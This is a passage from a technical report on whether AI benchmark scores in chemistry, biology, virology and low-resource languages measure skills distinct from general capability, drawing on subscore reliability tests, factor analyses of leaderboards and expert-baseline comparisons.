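With the same illustrative figures, a true correlation of 0.95 and a total reliability of 0.97, a subscore needs a reliability above 0.95² × 0.97 = 0.875. A 22-question chemistry subscore with a reliability of 0.60 falls short, so the total score is a better guide to a model's chemistry ability than the chemistry subscore is. A 400-question subscore with a reliability of 0.96 meets the requirement.

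These two reliabilities are consistent with each other. If every question carries the same amount of information, the reliability of n questions is n / (n + 14.7), which gives 0.60 for 22 questions and 0.96 for 400. The same formula shows how long a subscore must be to pass as the domain becomes less distinct:

| True correlation with the total | Reliability needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
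| 0.85 | 0.70 | 35 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 54 |
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 104 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 283 |

The 400 questions that were 40 problems in ten versions each would have a reliability of about 0.83 and would fail at a true correlation of 0.95.

Sinharay and colleagues report a survey of 25 human exams in which 16 had no subscore with added value. Even a subscore based on many questions can fail the test. In a 73-question school reading test, the 55 vocabulary questions had a reliability of 0.85, below the threshold of 0.87. The threshold was that high because those questions made up most of the total.

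A subscore that fails Haberman's test is, on its own, a less accurate measure of the skill than the total score, but it may still contain information. On the teachers' exam, the science subscore failed because its accuracy was 0.72 and the total's was 0.79, but a weighted average of the two reached 0.83. Similarly, a chemistry benchmark that fails the test can still improve an estimate of a model's chemistry ability when combined with the model's capability index.

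The inputs to Haberman's method are estimates, but *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that the method ignores sampling variability. Sinharay (2019) showed how to account for it with standard significance tests. AI researchers have particular reason to use these tests because their samples often contain a few dozen models, whereas the teachers' exam had several thousand candidates.

### Benchmark-specific skills in 4,000 open models

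Hardy and colleagues looked for skills specific to individual benchmarks in a much larger sample. They analysed nearly 88 million answers from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested openly released models. The answers covered six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH (hard school mathematics), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks), MuSR (multi-step reasoning without strict logic) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

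They compared six possible structures. Fitting thousands of questions at once was infeasible, so they drew 400 small random samples of questions and fitted the structures to each sample. RMSEA measures how far a structure's predicted correlations are from the observed ones, and values up to 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers it was not fitted to, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

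| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures an unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | All benchmarks measure the same ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, and the abilities correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
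| Bifactor | A general factor plus an uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure because it does well at both predicting answers and reproducing the correlations between benchmarks. Independent factors predict answers equally well but fail to reproduce the correlations, while the correlated bifactor structure reproduces the correlations but predicts answers less well. However, the bifactor structure scored 0.80 on the CFI, another common index of fit, below the usual standard of 0.95. All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks relate to each other.

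A good fit was also weak evidence for benchmark-specific skills. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, the flexible ones still fitted well. They also found many pairs of questions whose answers remained related after accounting for every factor. What these questions share doesn't follow the benchmark labels, and could be an answer format or a trick that some models have learned.

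A separate analysis divided the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. The largest share, 43%, came from some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't affect how models rank. Contributors, the people or organisations that submitted the models, accounted for 8.6%, more than model architecture (4.2%) and the type of deployment or tuning (1.9%) together. Contributors also differ in training data, computing budgets and whether they documented their models, so the 8.6% can't be attributed to a single cause. Interactions between the benchmark and one or more of contributor, architecture and type add up to about 15%. These interactions are the analysis's closest measure of specialisation, because they reflect particular groups of models doing better on particular benchmarks.

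The specific factors were hard to measure. The next table gives each factor's reliability, its change with a tenfold increase in model size, and its change for models with a chat template, the input format that instruction-tuned models expect.

| Factor | Reliability | Tenfold larger model | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.85 | +1.05 | −0.22 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | −0.08 | +1.82 |
| MATH | 0.62 | +0.13 | +0.29 |
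| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | 0.29 | +0.04 | −1.03 |
| BBH | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The reliabilities come from small samples of questions, so a full benchmark would measure its specific factor better. Still, only instruction following and mathematics stand out clearly from noise. GPQA is the only science benchmark of the six, and little of what it measures beyond general capability was repeatable here.

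Size mostly raises the general factor, except that bigger models gain more on MMLU-Pro than their general capability predicts, probably because they can store more facts. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, affects the specific factors much more. On a stability index from 0 to 1, the gain on IFEval scored 0.99, while the losses on MuSR and GPQA scored 0.47 and 0.44. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may slightly impair looser kinds of reasoning. However, their data are observational and the chat template is also a prompt setting, so part of these effects may come from how the leaderboard ran the models.

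The choice of score matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Any residual depends on what the analyst subtracts first. Kearns, who regards the usual general factor as largely a proxy for model size, used the accuracy of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 BBH tasks, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. For these tasks, the leaderboard counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not affect the results.

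Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each of an AI model's abilities depend on the logarithm of its number of parameters. It also corrects for guessing and allows for the S-shaped relation between size and accuracy. An ordinary factor analysis of the same data produced a dominant factor, which disappeared when size was included. Including size also improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity. The new ability estimates predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit better than a method based on principal components did.

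Kearns agrees with Hardy and colleagues that the dominant factor rises with model size. Hardy and colleagues treat the factor as a real general capability that larger models have more of, while Kearns treats size as a design choice that should help explain abilities but not be mistaken for one. Ideally, a domain skill should still show up under both approaches. Kearns's approach is difficult to apply to leading commercial models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Kearns also kept every model with complete results, so variants of one base model count as separate observations.

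### Three signs of a real skill

If a domain skill is real, separate tests of it should correlate more than general capability predicts. Kearns gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, which should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and less with tests of geography or history (discriminant validity). In the earlier example of two chemistry tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the general factor left 0.08 of their correlation unexplained. If both tests have a reliability of 0.95, their specific variances are 0.14 and 0.31, so their specific parts correlate at 0.08 / √(0.14 × 0.31) = 0.38. That would be modest evidence of a shared chemistry skill, provided that neither a shared format nor refusals explain the overlap.

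The pattern should also hold in models that played no part in finding it. A random split of a leaderboard is a weak check, because variants of one base model will land on both sides. A stricter check keeps each family together and tests whether a domain factor found in some developers' models reappears in the others'. "Claudiness" would be a good factor to test this way, since it may describe only one developer's models. Results from small samples should also be compared with chance. In the study of Humanity's Last Exam, subject labels appeared to explain about 3% of the variance in the main components even in simulations with 29 models and a single ability.

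The strongest sign of a real domain skill is that the residual predicts something outside the battery, such as experts' grades for laboratory protocols that the model writes. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that adding a subscore to the total can raise the share of variance explained in any outside measure by at most the reliability of the subscore's residual, the part that the total doesn't predict.

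This ceiling can be very low. The total score predicts 53% of the variance in the illustrative 22-question chemistry subscore. Only about 6 of the remaining 47 percentage points reflect true differences between models, and the rest is error, so the residual's reliability is about 0.12. Even if the experts were grading chemistry skill and nothing else, this subscore could explain at most 12 percentage points more of the variance in their grades. The residual of the 400-question subscore has a reliability of about 0.59.

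Evidence of this kind is rare even for human exams. Sinharay and colleagues found one example, an unpublished 1981 analysis in which subscores on a graduate psychology exam correlated with how many courses students had taken in the matching subjects.

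## Do chemistry and biology scores say anything a general score does not?

On multiple-choice tests of textbook knowledge, biology and chemistry scores add little to a general score. Two studies tested this directly, one with 4,272 models and one with 29. Both point that way, although the smaller study's data support a weaker conclusion than the one stated in the paper. Tests of practical laboratory skill are harder to judge, because their developers publish scores and expert baselines but rarely report how closely the scores correlate with a general index.

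### Biology and chemistry among 56 exam subjects

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in subjects from high school geography to professional law. The data cover 56 subjects and come from an archived version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. Correlations between raw scores on pairs of subjects range from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

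They then fitted two-parameter IRT curves that give each model a separate ability in every subject, and estimated a general trait alongside. To compare a subject with the general trait, picture its 4,272 ability values as an arrow in a space with one dimension per model. If the subject orders and spaces the models exactly as the general trait does, the two arrows point the same way. Xie and colleagues report the sine of the angle between them, which is 0 when the arrows coincide and 1 when they are unrelated. Each list of abilities has mean 0 and variance 1, so

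sine = √(1 − r²),

where r is the ordinary correlation between the subject and the general trait. The square of the sine is therefore the subject's unique variance.

| Subject | Sine | Unique variance | Rank correlation with general trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 0.056 | 0.3% | 0.997 |
| High school biology | 0.088 | 0.8% | 0.996 |
| High school chemistry | 0.104 | 1.1% | 0.984 |
| Virology | 0.109 | 1.2% | 0.981 |
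| College chemistry | 0.180 | 3.2% | 0.964 |
| College physics | 0.321 | 10% | 0.928 |
| High school physics | 0.426 | 18% | 0.906 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 56% | 0.442 |

The median sine across all 56 subjects is 0.106, so biology and virology are typical and college chemistry departs slightly more than most. The sine seems to depend on how much calculation a subject requires. Conceptual physics has a sine of 0.100, far below that of high school physics. When Xie and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the subject abilities, the largest component mainly separated the quantitative subjects from the rest. The little that college chemistry adds to a general score may therefore reflect skill at calculation rather than knowledge of chemistry.

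The biology figures are probably too small, because the method pulls subjects towards each other. It minimises the misfit to the answers plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the sines. Because the penalty applies to the sine rather than its square, it keeps pulling even when the angle is tiny, and it reduced professional psychology's sine to 0.000. Xie and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, so pooling the subjects improves predictions overall, but it could still erase a small skill specific to biology. Without the penalty, measurement error would inflate the sines. A subject with a reliability of 0.95 and no specific skill would show a sine of √0.05 = 0.22 from measurement error alone, which is more than college chemistry's 0.180.

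The definition of the general trait also favours subjects like biology. The trait is the list of abilities with the smallest total sine of its angles to all 56 subjects, so it lies near the direction most of them share. Most MMLU subjects test factual knowledge in medicine, law, history or the social sciences, and few test mathematics. If most of the subjects were mathematical, the general trait would be close to college mathematics, and biology would look like the exception.

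The method does not allow negative discrimination, so 2,589 questions, nearly a fifth of the total, ended up at zero and had no effect on the ability estimates. These questions cluster in virology and college chemistry, and also in abstract algebra, formal logic, high school mathematics and professional law. Models answered only 17.1% of them correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse on them. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, in which case it is right to ignore the questions. But if some of them are hard questions that only a specialist would get right, the method discarded the ones most likely to reveal a separate skill in virology or chemistry.

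The sample is less varied than its size suggests. About 98% of the models are community variants, meaning fine-tuned or merged versions of a fairly small set of base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters. Few of the variants are likely to have had much extra training in biology or chemistry, so the data can't show what deliberate training on one subject would do. Model sizes range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, which makes any general trait account for more of the variation in scores. Contamination would have the same effect, because a model that had memorised the whole test would score higher in every subject. One series of fine-tuned models takes 17 of the top 20 places in the ranking, and Hugging Face users had already questioned its scores.

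Even so, a large biology-specific skill would probably have shown up in the results, because the same method, with the same penalty and models, left more than half of the variance in college mathematics scores unexplained.

### The analysis of Humanity's Last Exam

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, three Stanford researchers draw a stronger conclusion from much less data. They argue that the exam's eight subject labels do not correspond to distinct abilities, and that a model's overall ability estimate is sufficient without the subject scores. Their main evidence is McDonald's hierarchical omega, a statistic meant to give the share of variance in a total score that comes from the general factor. They report 0.998, using the formula

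ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)),

where λ is a question's loading on the general factor and the sums run over all 428 questions.

This formula can't detect subject factors. The full version of hierarchical omega has an extra term in the denominator for each group factor, so anything the chemistry questions share among themselves lowers the result. The Stanford researchers calculated the loadings from an IRT model with a single ability and no group factors, so their formula lacks those terms. Without them, it is close to a reliability coefficient for a test assumed to have one dimension.

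Reliability rises with length. If all n questions have the same loading, the formula becomes

ω = nλ² / (nλ² + 1 − λ²).

With 428 questions, even a weak loading of 0.3 gives an omega of 0.977. The subject-level results follow the same pattern, from 0.936 for the 18 engineering questions to 0.994 for the 122 biology and medicine questions. Lengthening the engineering test to 122 questions of the same quality would raise its omega to 0.990, so length accounts for almost all of the difference.

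The result can be misleading. Suppose a test has 214 chemistry questions and 214 history questions, and every question loads 0.5 on a general factor and 0.5 on a factor for its own subject. Ability in chemistry and ability in history would then correlate at only 0.5. The general factor would account for about 66% of the variance in total scores, but the one-factor formula would put that share above 99%.

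The researchers also estimated a separate ability for each of the four subjects with at least 50 questions. The correlation with overall ability was 0.873 for computer science, 0.866 for biology and medicine, 0.859 for humanities and social science, and 0.810 for mathematics. They interpret these correlations as showing that the subject scores are nearly redundant with the overall score. But the overall estimate includes each subject's own questions, and biology and medicine supplies 122 of the 428. If the spread of scores on each part of the test is proportional to its number of questions, a correlation of 0.866 with the whole test corresponds to about 0.75 with the other 306 questions.

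These correlations are also hard to reconcile with the omegas. If biology's 0.994 were a true reliability, almost none of the variation in biology scores would be noise. Since biology correlates at 0.866 with overall ability, about a quarter of its variance would then be reliable but not explained by overall ability. The biology score would easily pass Haberman's test, and the subject labels would add a good deal of information.

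Neither number deserves that much trust, because each question's discrimination and difficulty are estimated from only 29 right-or-wrong answers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks typically have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which standard IRT software was developed. In the Stanford results, ranking the models by estimated ability and by plain accuracy on the same answers gives a rank correlation of 0.857. Biology ability and overall ability have a rank correlation of 0.922. Two ways of scoring the same answers therefore disagree more than biology disagrees with the whole test, and estimation error could account for all of biology's apparent independence.

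The strongest evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that residual correlations averaged −0.462 for pairs of questions from the same subject and −0.466 for pairs from different subjects. Biology's 122 questions form 7,381 pairs, more than 40% of all the same-subject pairs in the test, so a strong biology factor should have made the two averages clearly different. Chemistry's 22 questions form only 231 of the more than 15,000 same-subject pairs, so even a sizeable chemistry factor could have little effect on the average.

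There are too few chemistry questions for any other test either. The models got 17% of all the questions right on average, so a typical model would get about four of the 22 chemistry questions right, give or take two. The researchers decline to interpret the chemistry, physics and engineering correlations.

The full exam would allow a better test. Its 2,500 questions include roughly 175 in chemistry (about 7%) and 275 in biology or medicine (about 11%). The Stanford researchers left out the short-answer questions, which make up three quarters of the exam, because scoring them requires another language model to extract the answers.

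### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Before either of these studies, *Safetywashing* (2024) measured the link between biology, chemistry and general capability. It examined whether benchmarks that developers present as safety measures track something other than capability. It combined several capability benchmarks into one score per model and correlated that score with each safety benchmark, including WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons.

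| Test | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| WMDP chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |
| GPQA | 0.777 | 0.772 |

The signs for WMDP are negative because the study reversed the scoring, so models that know more get lower safety scores. More capable models answered more of the questions correctly. The capability score accounts for 77% of the variance in the biology results and 66% in the chemistry results.

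This leaves much more room for a chemistry-specific skill than MMLU does. Measurement error doesn't obviously explain the gap. If WMDP chemistry had a reliability of 0.95 and the capability score 0.97, correcting for error would raise the correlation only from 0.811 to about 0.845. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPQA, which had the lowest correlation of the four tests in that sample, had the highest loading of any benchmark in the 2026 analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues. Many of the earlier models were probably close to guessing on GPQA, which left little real variation to correlate with anything. A low correlation in one generation of models is therefore weak evidence of a separate skill. The four-axis capability index fits this reading, since it places WMDP's chemistry and biology questions on the same axis as GPQA and advanced mathematics.

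### Dedicated chemistry benchmarks

Chemistry has a large benchmark, ChemBench, but the data needed to separate chemistry from general capability are scarce. *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation* (Heidenreich) describes a 236-question version that balances topics and types of skill. Nineteen chemists answered it as a human baseline, and the models tested included GPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, written by members of the team, reports that leading models already outperformed the chemists on significant portions of the benchmark.

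A test of 236 questions is long enough to detect a moderately distinct chemistry skill if enough models take it under the same conditions, which is harder to arrange than a long enough test. In *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory*, Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025) applied IRT to language-model benchmarks and found that much of the variation in rankings came from how evaluators implemented the test rather than from differences in capability. ChemBench, which all three researchers had also worked on, evaluates the text that a model writes. Its software first searches for an answer with fixed patterns and, if that fails, uses another language model to find it. A model that formats its answers unusually could therefore appear weaker in chemistry than it is.

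Public records of individual answers cover even fewer models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemCoTBench* data set, which covers tasks such as editing a molecule or predicting a reaction, has 1,144 questions but results for only two models. The lab's *ChemX* data set has 143 questions and results for three models. With two models, any two tests on which the models' scores differ correlate at exactly 1 or −1, so a factor analysis would be uninformative.

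### From recall to laboratory work

Knowing textbook biology and being able to help in a laboratory could be different abilities, so developers have built tests of laboratory ability. LAB-Bench (2024) covers tasks such as reading scientific figures, finding errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. Several models have come close to the maximum score on parts of it, so Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built a harder successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks. Most of the new questions require written answers instead of multiple choice, and many require the model to find the right paper, file or database entry first.

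Scores fell by between 26 and 46 percentage points from the old test to the new one, depending on the model and the type of task. Every model did worse, and most of the drop is common to all of them. Only the part that differs between models could change their order, and some of that part comes from skills that are not specific to biology. Laurent and colleagues attribute the largest drops to tasks where a model must find the right source and then locate a figure, table or supplementary file within it. A model that is good at searching long documents would do well at this in law or history too.

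Results on the sequence tasks support the same conclusion. When Laurent and colleagues let the models run code, scores rose substantially and the differences between models narrowed. Without code, a model can know what to do and still fail by miscopying one letter in a sequence thousands of letters long. A residual on these tasks may therefore reflect how carefully a model handles exact text, or which tools the evaluator provided.

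Performance also varied within the sequence tasks. Models did worst at picking out specific stretches of a sequence, for example to design primers, the short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction, and better at judging a sequence as a whole. All the models tested showed this pattern, so much of it again reflects differences in difficulty. The 400 questions in the sequence section consist of 20 question types with 20 variants each. If a model's errors on variants of one type correlate at 0.5, the 400 questions provide as much information as 38 independent ones. The section on designing a complete cloning procedure has only 14 questions.

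A separate set of agent tasks from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which includes writing code for a laboratory robot, shows a similar pattern. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models did best, and beat the expert baselines, on well-documented tasks that mainly require code. They were closer to the human level on tasks that call for biological creativity. Results like these link much of the score to coding ability, which general indices already measure.

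None of these tests covers physical work at the bench. Laurent and colleagues note that LABBench2 leaves out laboratory execution, ambiguous goals and projects lasting days or weeks, among other things. Trials with novices are needed to find out whether models with high scores give useful help to people in a laboratory.

### Scores against expert baselines

The best-known test of practical laboratory knowledge is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting experiments. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review, 221 of them with an image. In the multiple-response format, a model must select every correct statement to get credit for a question.

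In the original 2025 results, reported in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology benchmarks and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025.

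Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the VCT and three related tests, and the model outscored every expert on the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a later score for the newest test, World Class Bio. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) adds results for 13 models, including the company's open-weight model, Beam.

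| Test | What it covers | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, all 322 questions | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3), 52.0% (GPT-5.5 pre-release) |
| VCT, text-only questions | The same, without images | 21.1% | 52% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | All below the model | 56.2% (GPT-5.5 pre-release) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with selected pathogens | 31% | 48.3% to 61% (Reflection AI's 13 models), 64.7% (GPT-5.5 pre-release) |
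| World Class Bio, 96 questions | Rare specialist knowledge, written answers | Nearly all below GPT-5.5 | 53.2% (GPT-5.5 pre-release), 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Beating experts shows that models' biology scores are high, but models could do so even if those scores followed general capability perfectly. Comparison with people still helps explain why models specialise so little. On GPQA Diamond, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, people with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 69.7% in one study and 81.2% in another, while equally qualified people from other fields scored 21.9%. Human scientists spend years on one subject at the expense of the rest, whereas a large language model trains on text from all of them. Its developer has little reason to neglect any subject, unless it chooses to filter out biology as a precaution.

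Reflection AI says it built Beam for coding, reasoning and agent work, but the model still scored 52% on the VCT's 101 text-only questions, more than twice the expert average. That is what one would expect if virology scores mostly follow general capability. However, Beam's training included a good deal of selected scientific and technical material, which may have raised its score. The score also has a standard error of about 5 points.

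That kind of uncertainty is easy to overlook in the published figures. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but a margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the model repeats the same questions. A different set of 322 virology questions could easily give a result 3 points higher or lower. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the top five models in Reflection AI's comparison are within one point of each other, so their order is almost no evidence of which has more knowledge.

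The age of the questions also matters. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied IRT to biology benchmarks on knowledge that can serve both research and harm. It found that many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Once most models answer a question correctly, the remaining variation is largely noise. A benchmark full of such questions will correlate less strongly with general capability, even if biology has not become any more independent of it.

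SecureBio now publishes a biology index, which it describes as an aggregate of its evaluations calculated with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Plotting the two indices against each other for the same models would be the most direct check available on how far biology departs from general capability, but the announcement does not include that comparison.

### How refusals change the ranking

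That comparison would first require deciding how to score refusals, because refusal rates on these tests vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested with the developer's biology filter switched off, refused 0.1%. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones.

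On World Class Bio, the ranking of GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.5 pre-release version in specialist biology depends on how refusals are scored, which has nothing to do with biology. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, ahead of the pre-release version's 53.2%. But it refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as errors would cut its score to about 48%, putting it behind.

Some evaluators leave out models that refuse too many questions. IQuest Lab's *UBio ARCK*, a life sciences leaderboard, lists no Claude models because they refused a substantial share of the questions. A factor analysis of that leaderboard could not cover Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The omission matters because models whose biology scores differ from what their general capability would predict are most likely to come from developers that restrict biology more than their rivals do.

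## Do scores in low-resource languages follow general capability?

When every model loses ten points as an exam moves from English to Swahili, the result is only a level gap, and English scores still predict Swahili scores exactly. A residual exists only where models lose different amounts. In this invented example, four models lose ten points on average in both cases:

| Model | English | Swahili, equal losses | Swahili, unequal losses |
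|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 58 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 52 |
| Average | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| Correlation with English | | 1.00 | 0.82 |

If the models' scores drop by unequal amounts from English to Swahili, model B falls behind model C, and English scores account for about two thirds of the variance in Swahili scores (0.82² = 0.67). The average gap between English and Swahili scores is ten points whether the drops are equal or unequal, so we can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

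Models can lose different numbers of percentage points in translation without any residual, because scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose an exam has a slope of 1 and translation raises its difficulty by 0.5 for every model. A model that scored 95% in English falls to 92%, and one that scored 60% falls to 48%. Both scores are exactly what the models' general capability predicts. Rank correlations avoid this problem because the order of the models stays the same.

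### How much of the gap differs between models

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali et al., 2026) separated the two kinds of gap for seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. The ranking of languages by difficulty was largely similar across models. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), had a median of about 0.75 across the benchmarks.

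After allowing for the model and the benchmark, languages typically differed by about 8 points on knowledge tests and 9 on reasoning tests. Most of that difference can be predicted from a language's script, family, distance from English and amount of digital text, which explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests.

The residual is the part of a score specific to one pairing of model and language. On knowledge tests its standard deviation was 4.4 points, compared with 14.9 for the models' overall scores. These figures imply that, averaged over many knowledge tests, scores in two languages would correlate across models at 14.9² / (14.9² + 4.4²) = 0.92. On reasoning tests the standard deviations were 5.3 points for the residual and 5.7 for the overall scores, which gives a correlation of only 0.54. The residuals are about the same size on both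 kinds of test, so the correlation is lower mainly because these models' overall reasoning scores are much closer together.

The estimate of the pairing effect is probably low, because Uppadhyay and colleagues first removed two differences between models that also affect languages unequally: how each model splits text into pieces, and how closely its internal processing of a language resembles its processing of English. But two of the seven models come from Sarvam, an Indian developer that specialises in Indian languages, so the sample may contain more specialisation than a random one. Seven models are also too few for precise estimates. The pairing effects recur across benchmarks, but five of the nine knowledge benchmarks are translations of MMLU or its harder successor, so repeated results may come from the same questions.

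### Native exams in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) avoids translated questions by using exams written in each language. It collects over 220,000 four-option questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. Averaged over 91 languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7%, GPT-5.5 77.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 74.5% and GPT-5.4-mini 70.1%. Newer models have since replaced all four. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.3%.

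For each language, Romanou and colleagues compared the ranking of the models with their ranking by average score across all languages. The median rank correlation was 0.952 and the mean 0.859. The mean is lower because a small group of languages correlates weakly, as this selection shows:

| Language | Questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Best model in that language | Rank correlation with overall ranking |
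|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu (India) | 11,237 | 83.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.984 |
| Turkish | 2,765 | 94.3% | GPT-5.5, 94.8% | 0.983 |
| Indonesian | 11,045 | 87.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.982 |
| Nepali | 1,316 | 90.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.980 |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 642 | 42.7% | GPT-5.5, 47.0% | 0.626 |
| Dagbani (Ghana) | 1,160 | 56.0% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.609 |
| Ewe (Ghana) | 350 | 45.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.458 |
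| Maithili (India) | 245 | 37.1% | Gemma 3 12B, 47.1% | 0.380 |
| Tangale (Nigeria) | 273 | 25.3% | Mistral 7B, 34.1% | 0.166 |
| Oromo (Ethiopia) | 993 | 23.3% | Gemma 3 4B, 27.0% | 0.007 |

The Oromo scores contain almost no information, so their correlation of 0.007 with general capability doesn't show that ability in Oromo is independent of it. Guessing on 993 four-option questions gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If two dozen models all guessed, the luckiest would score nearly 28%, higher than the best actual score. Either none of the models knew enough Oromo to answer, or the answer key is faulty.

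Mistral 7B's lead in Tangale is too large to be luck alone, but it may still have nothing to do with knowledge. A model that favours one answer letter can score above 25% if that letter is correct more often than the others.

The high correlations also need some caution because the models' average scores range from 35% to 80%, and a spread that wide tends to make rankings agree. They are also correlations with the average over all 91 languages, not with an index of general capability. Romanou and colleagues tested the models on English translations of every question as well. By this report's calculation, the rank correlation between average scores in the original languages and in English is 0.95 across the 23 models in their main results. Multilingual ability therefore follows English performance closely when weak and strong models are in the same sample.

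Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score in 55 languages and scored below another model in 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of those 36.

### African and Asian languages

Older results show how much models with the same English score can differ in African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiled scores on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, in English and 14 African languages.

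| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama 4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 |
| Lugha-Llama 8B | 31.3 | 21.0 | 10.3 |

The first four models score within 1.5 points of each other in English but are 23.5 points apart in African languages, a spread that English performance alone could not have predicted. The rank correlation between English and African-language scores, calculated for this report, is 0.71 across all seven models and 0.83 without Llama 4. Llama 4 scored 11% on the English knowledge test, where guessing would give 25%, so the evaluation software probably failed to read its answers. With so few models, either correlation could easily be off by 0.3.

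More recent models still have large gaps between languages, but they tend to fail on the same ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense since updated with 2026 models, has two parts. One part has 103 four-option questions translated into 131 language varieties. For the other, native speakers of 136 varieties wrote 100 two-option questions per variety about local food, customs and daily life.

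On the translated questions, GPT-5.4 scored 99% in Peruvian Spanish, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99% in Finnish and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in English. All three did worst in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, scoring 28%, 20% and 32% respectively. These scores are all within two standard errors of guessing, so they can't be used to determine which model is best at the language.

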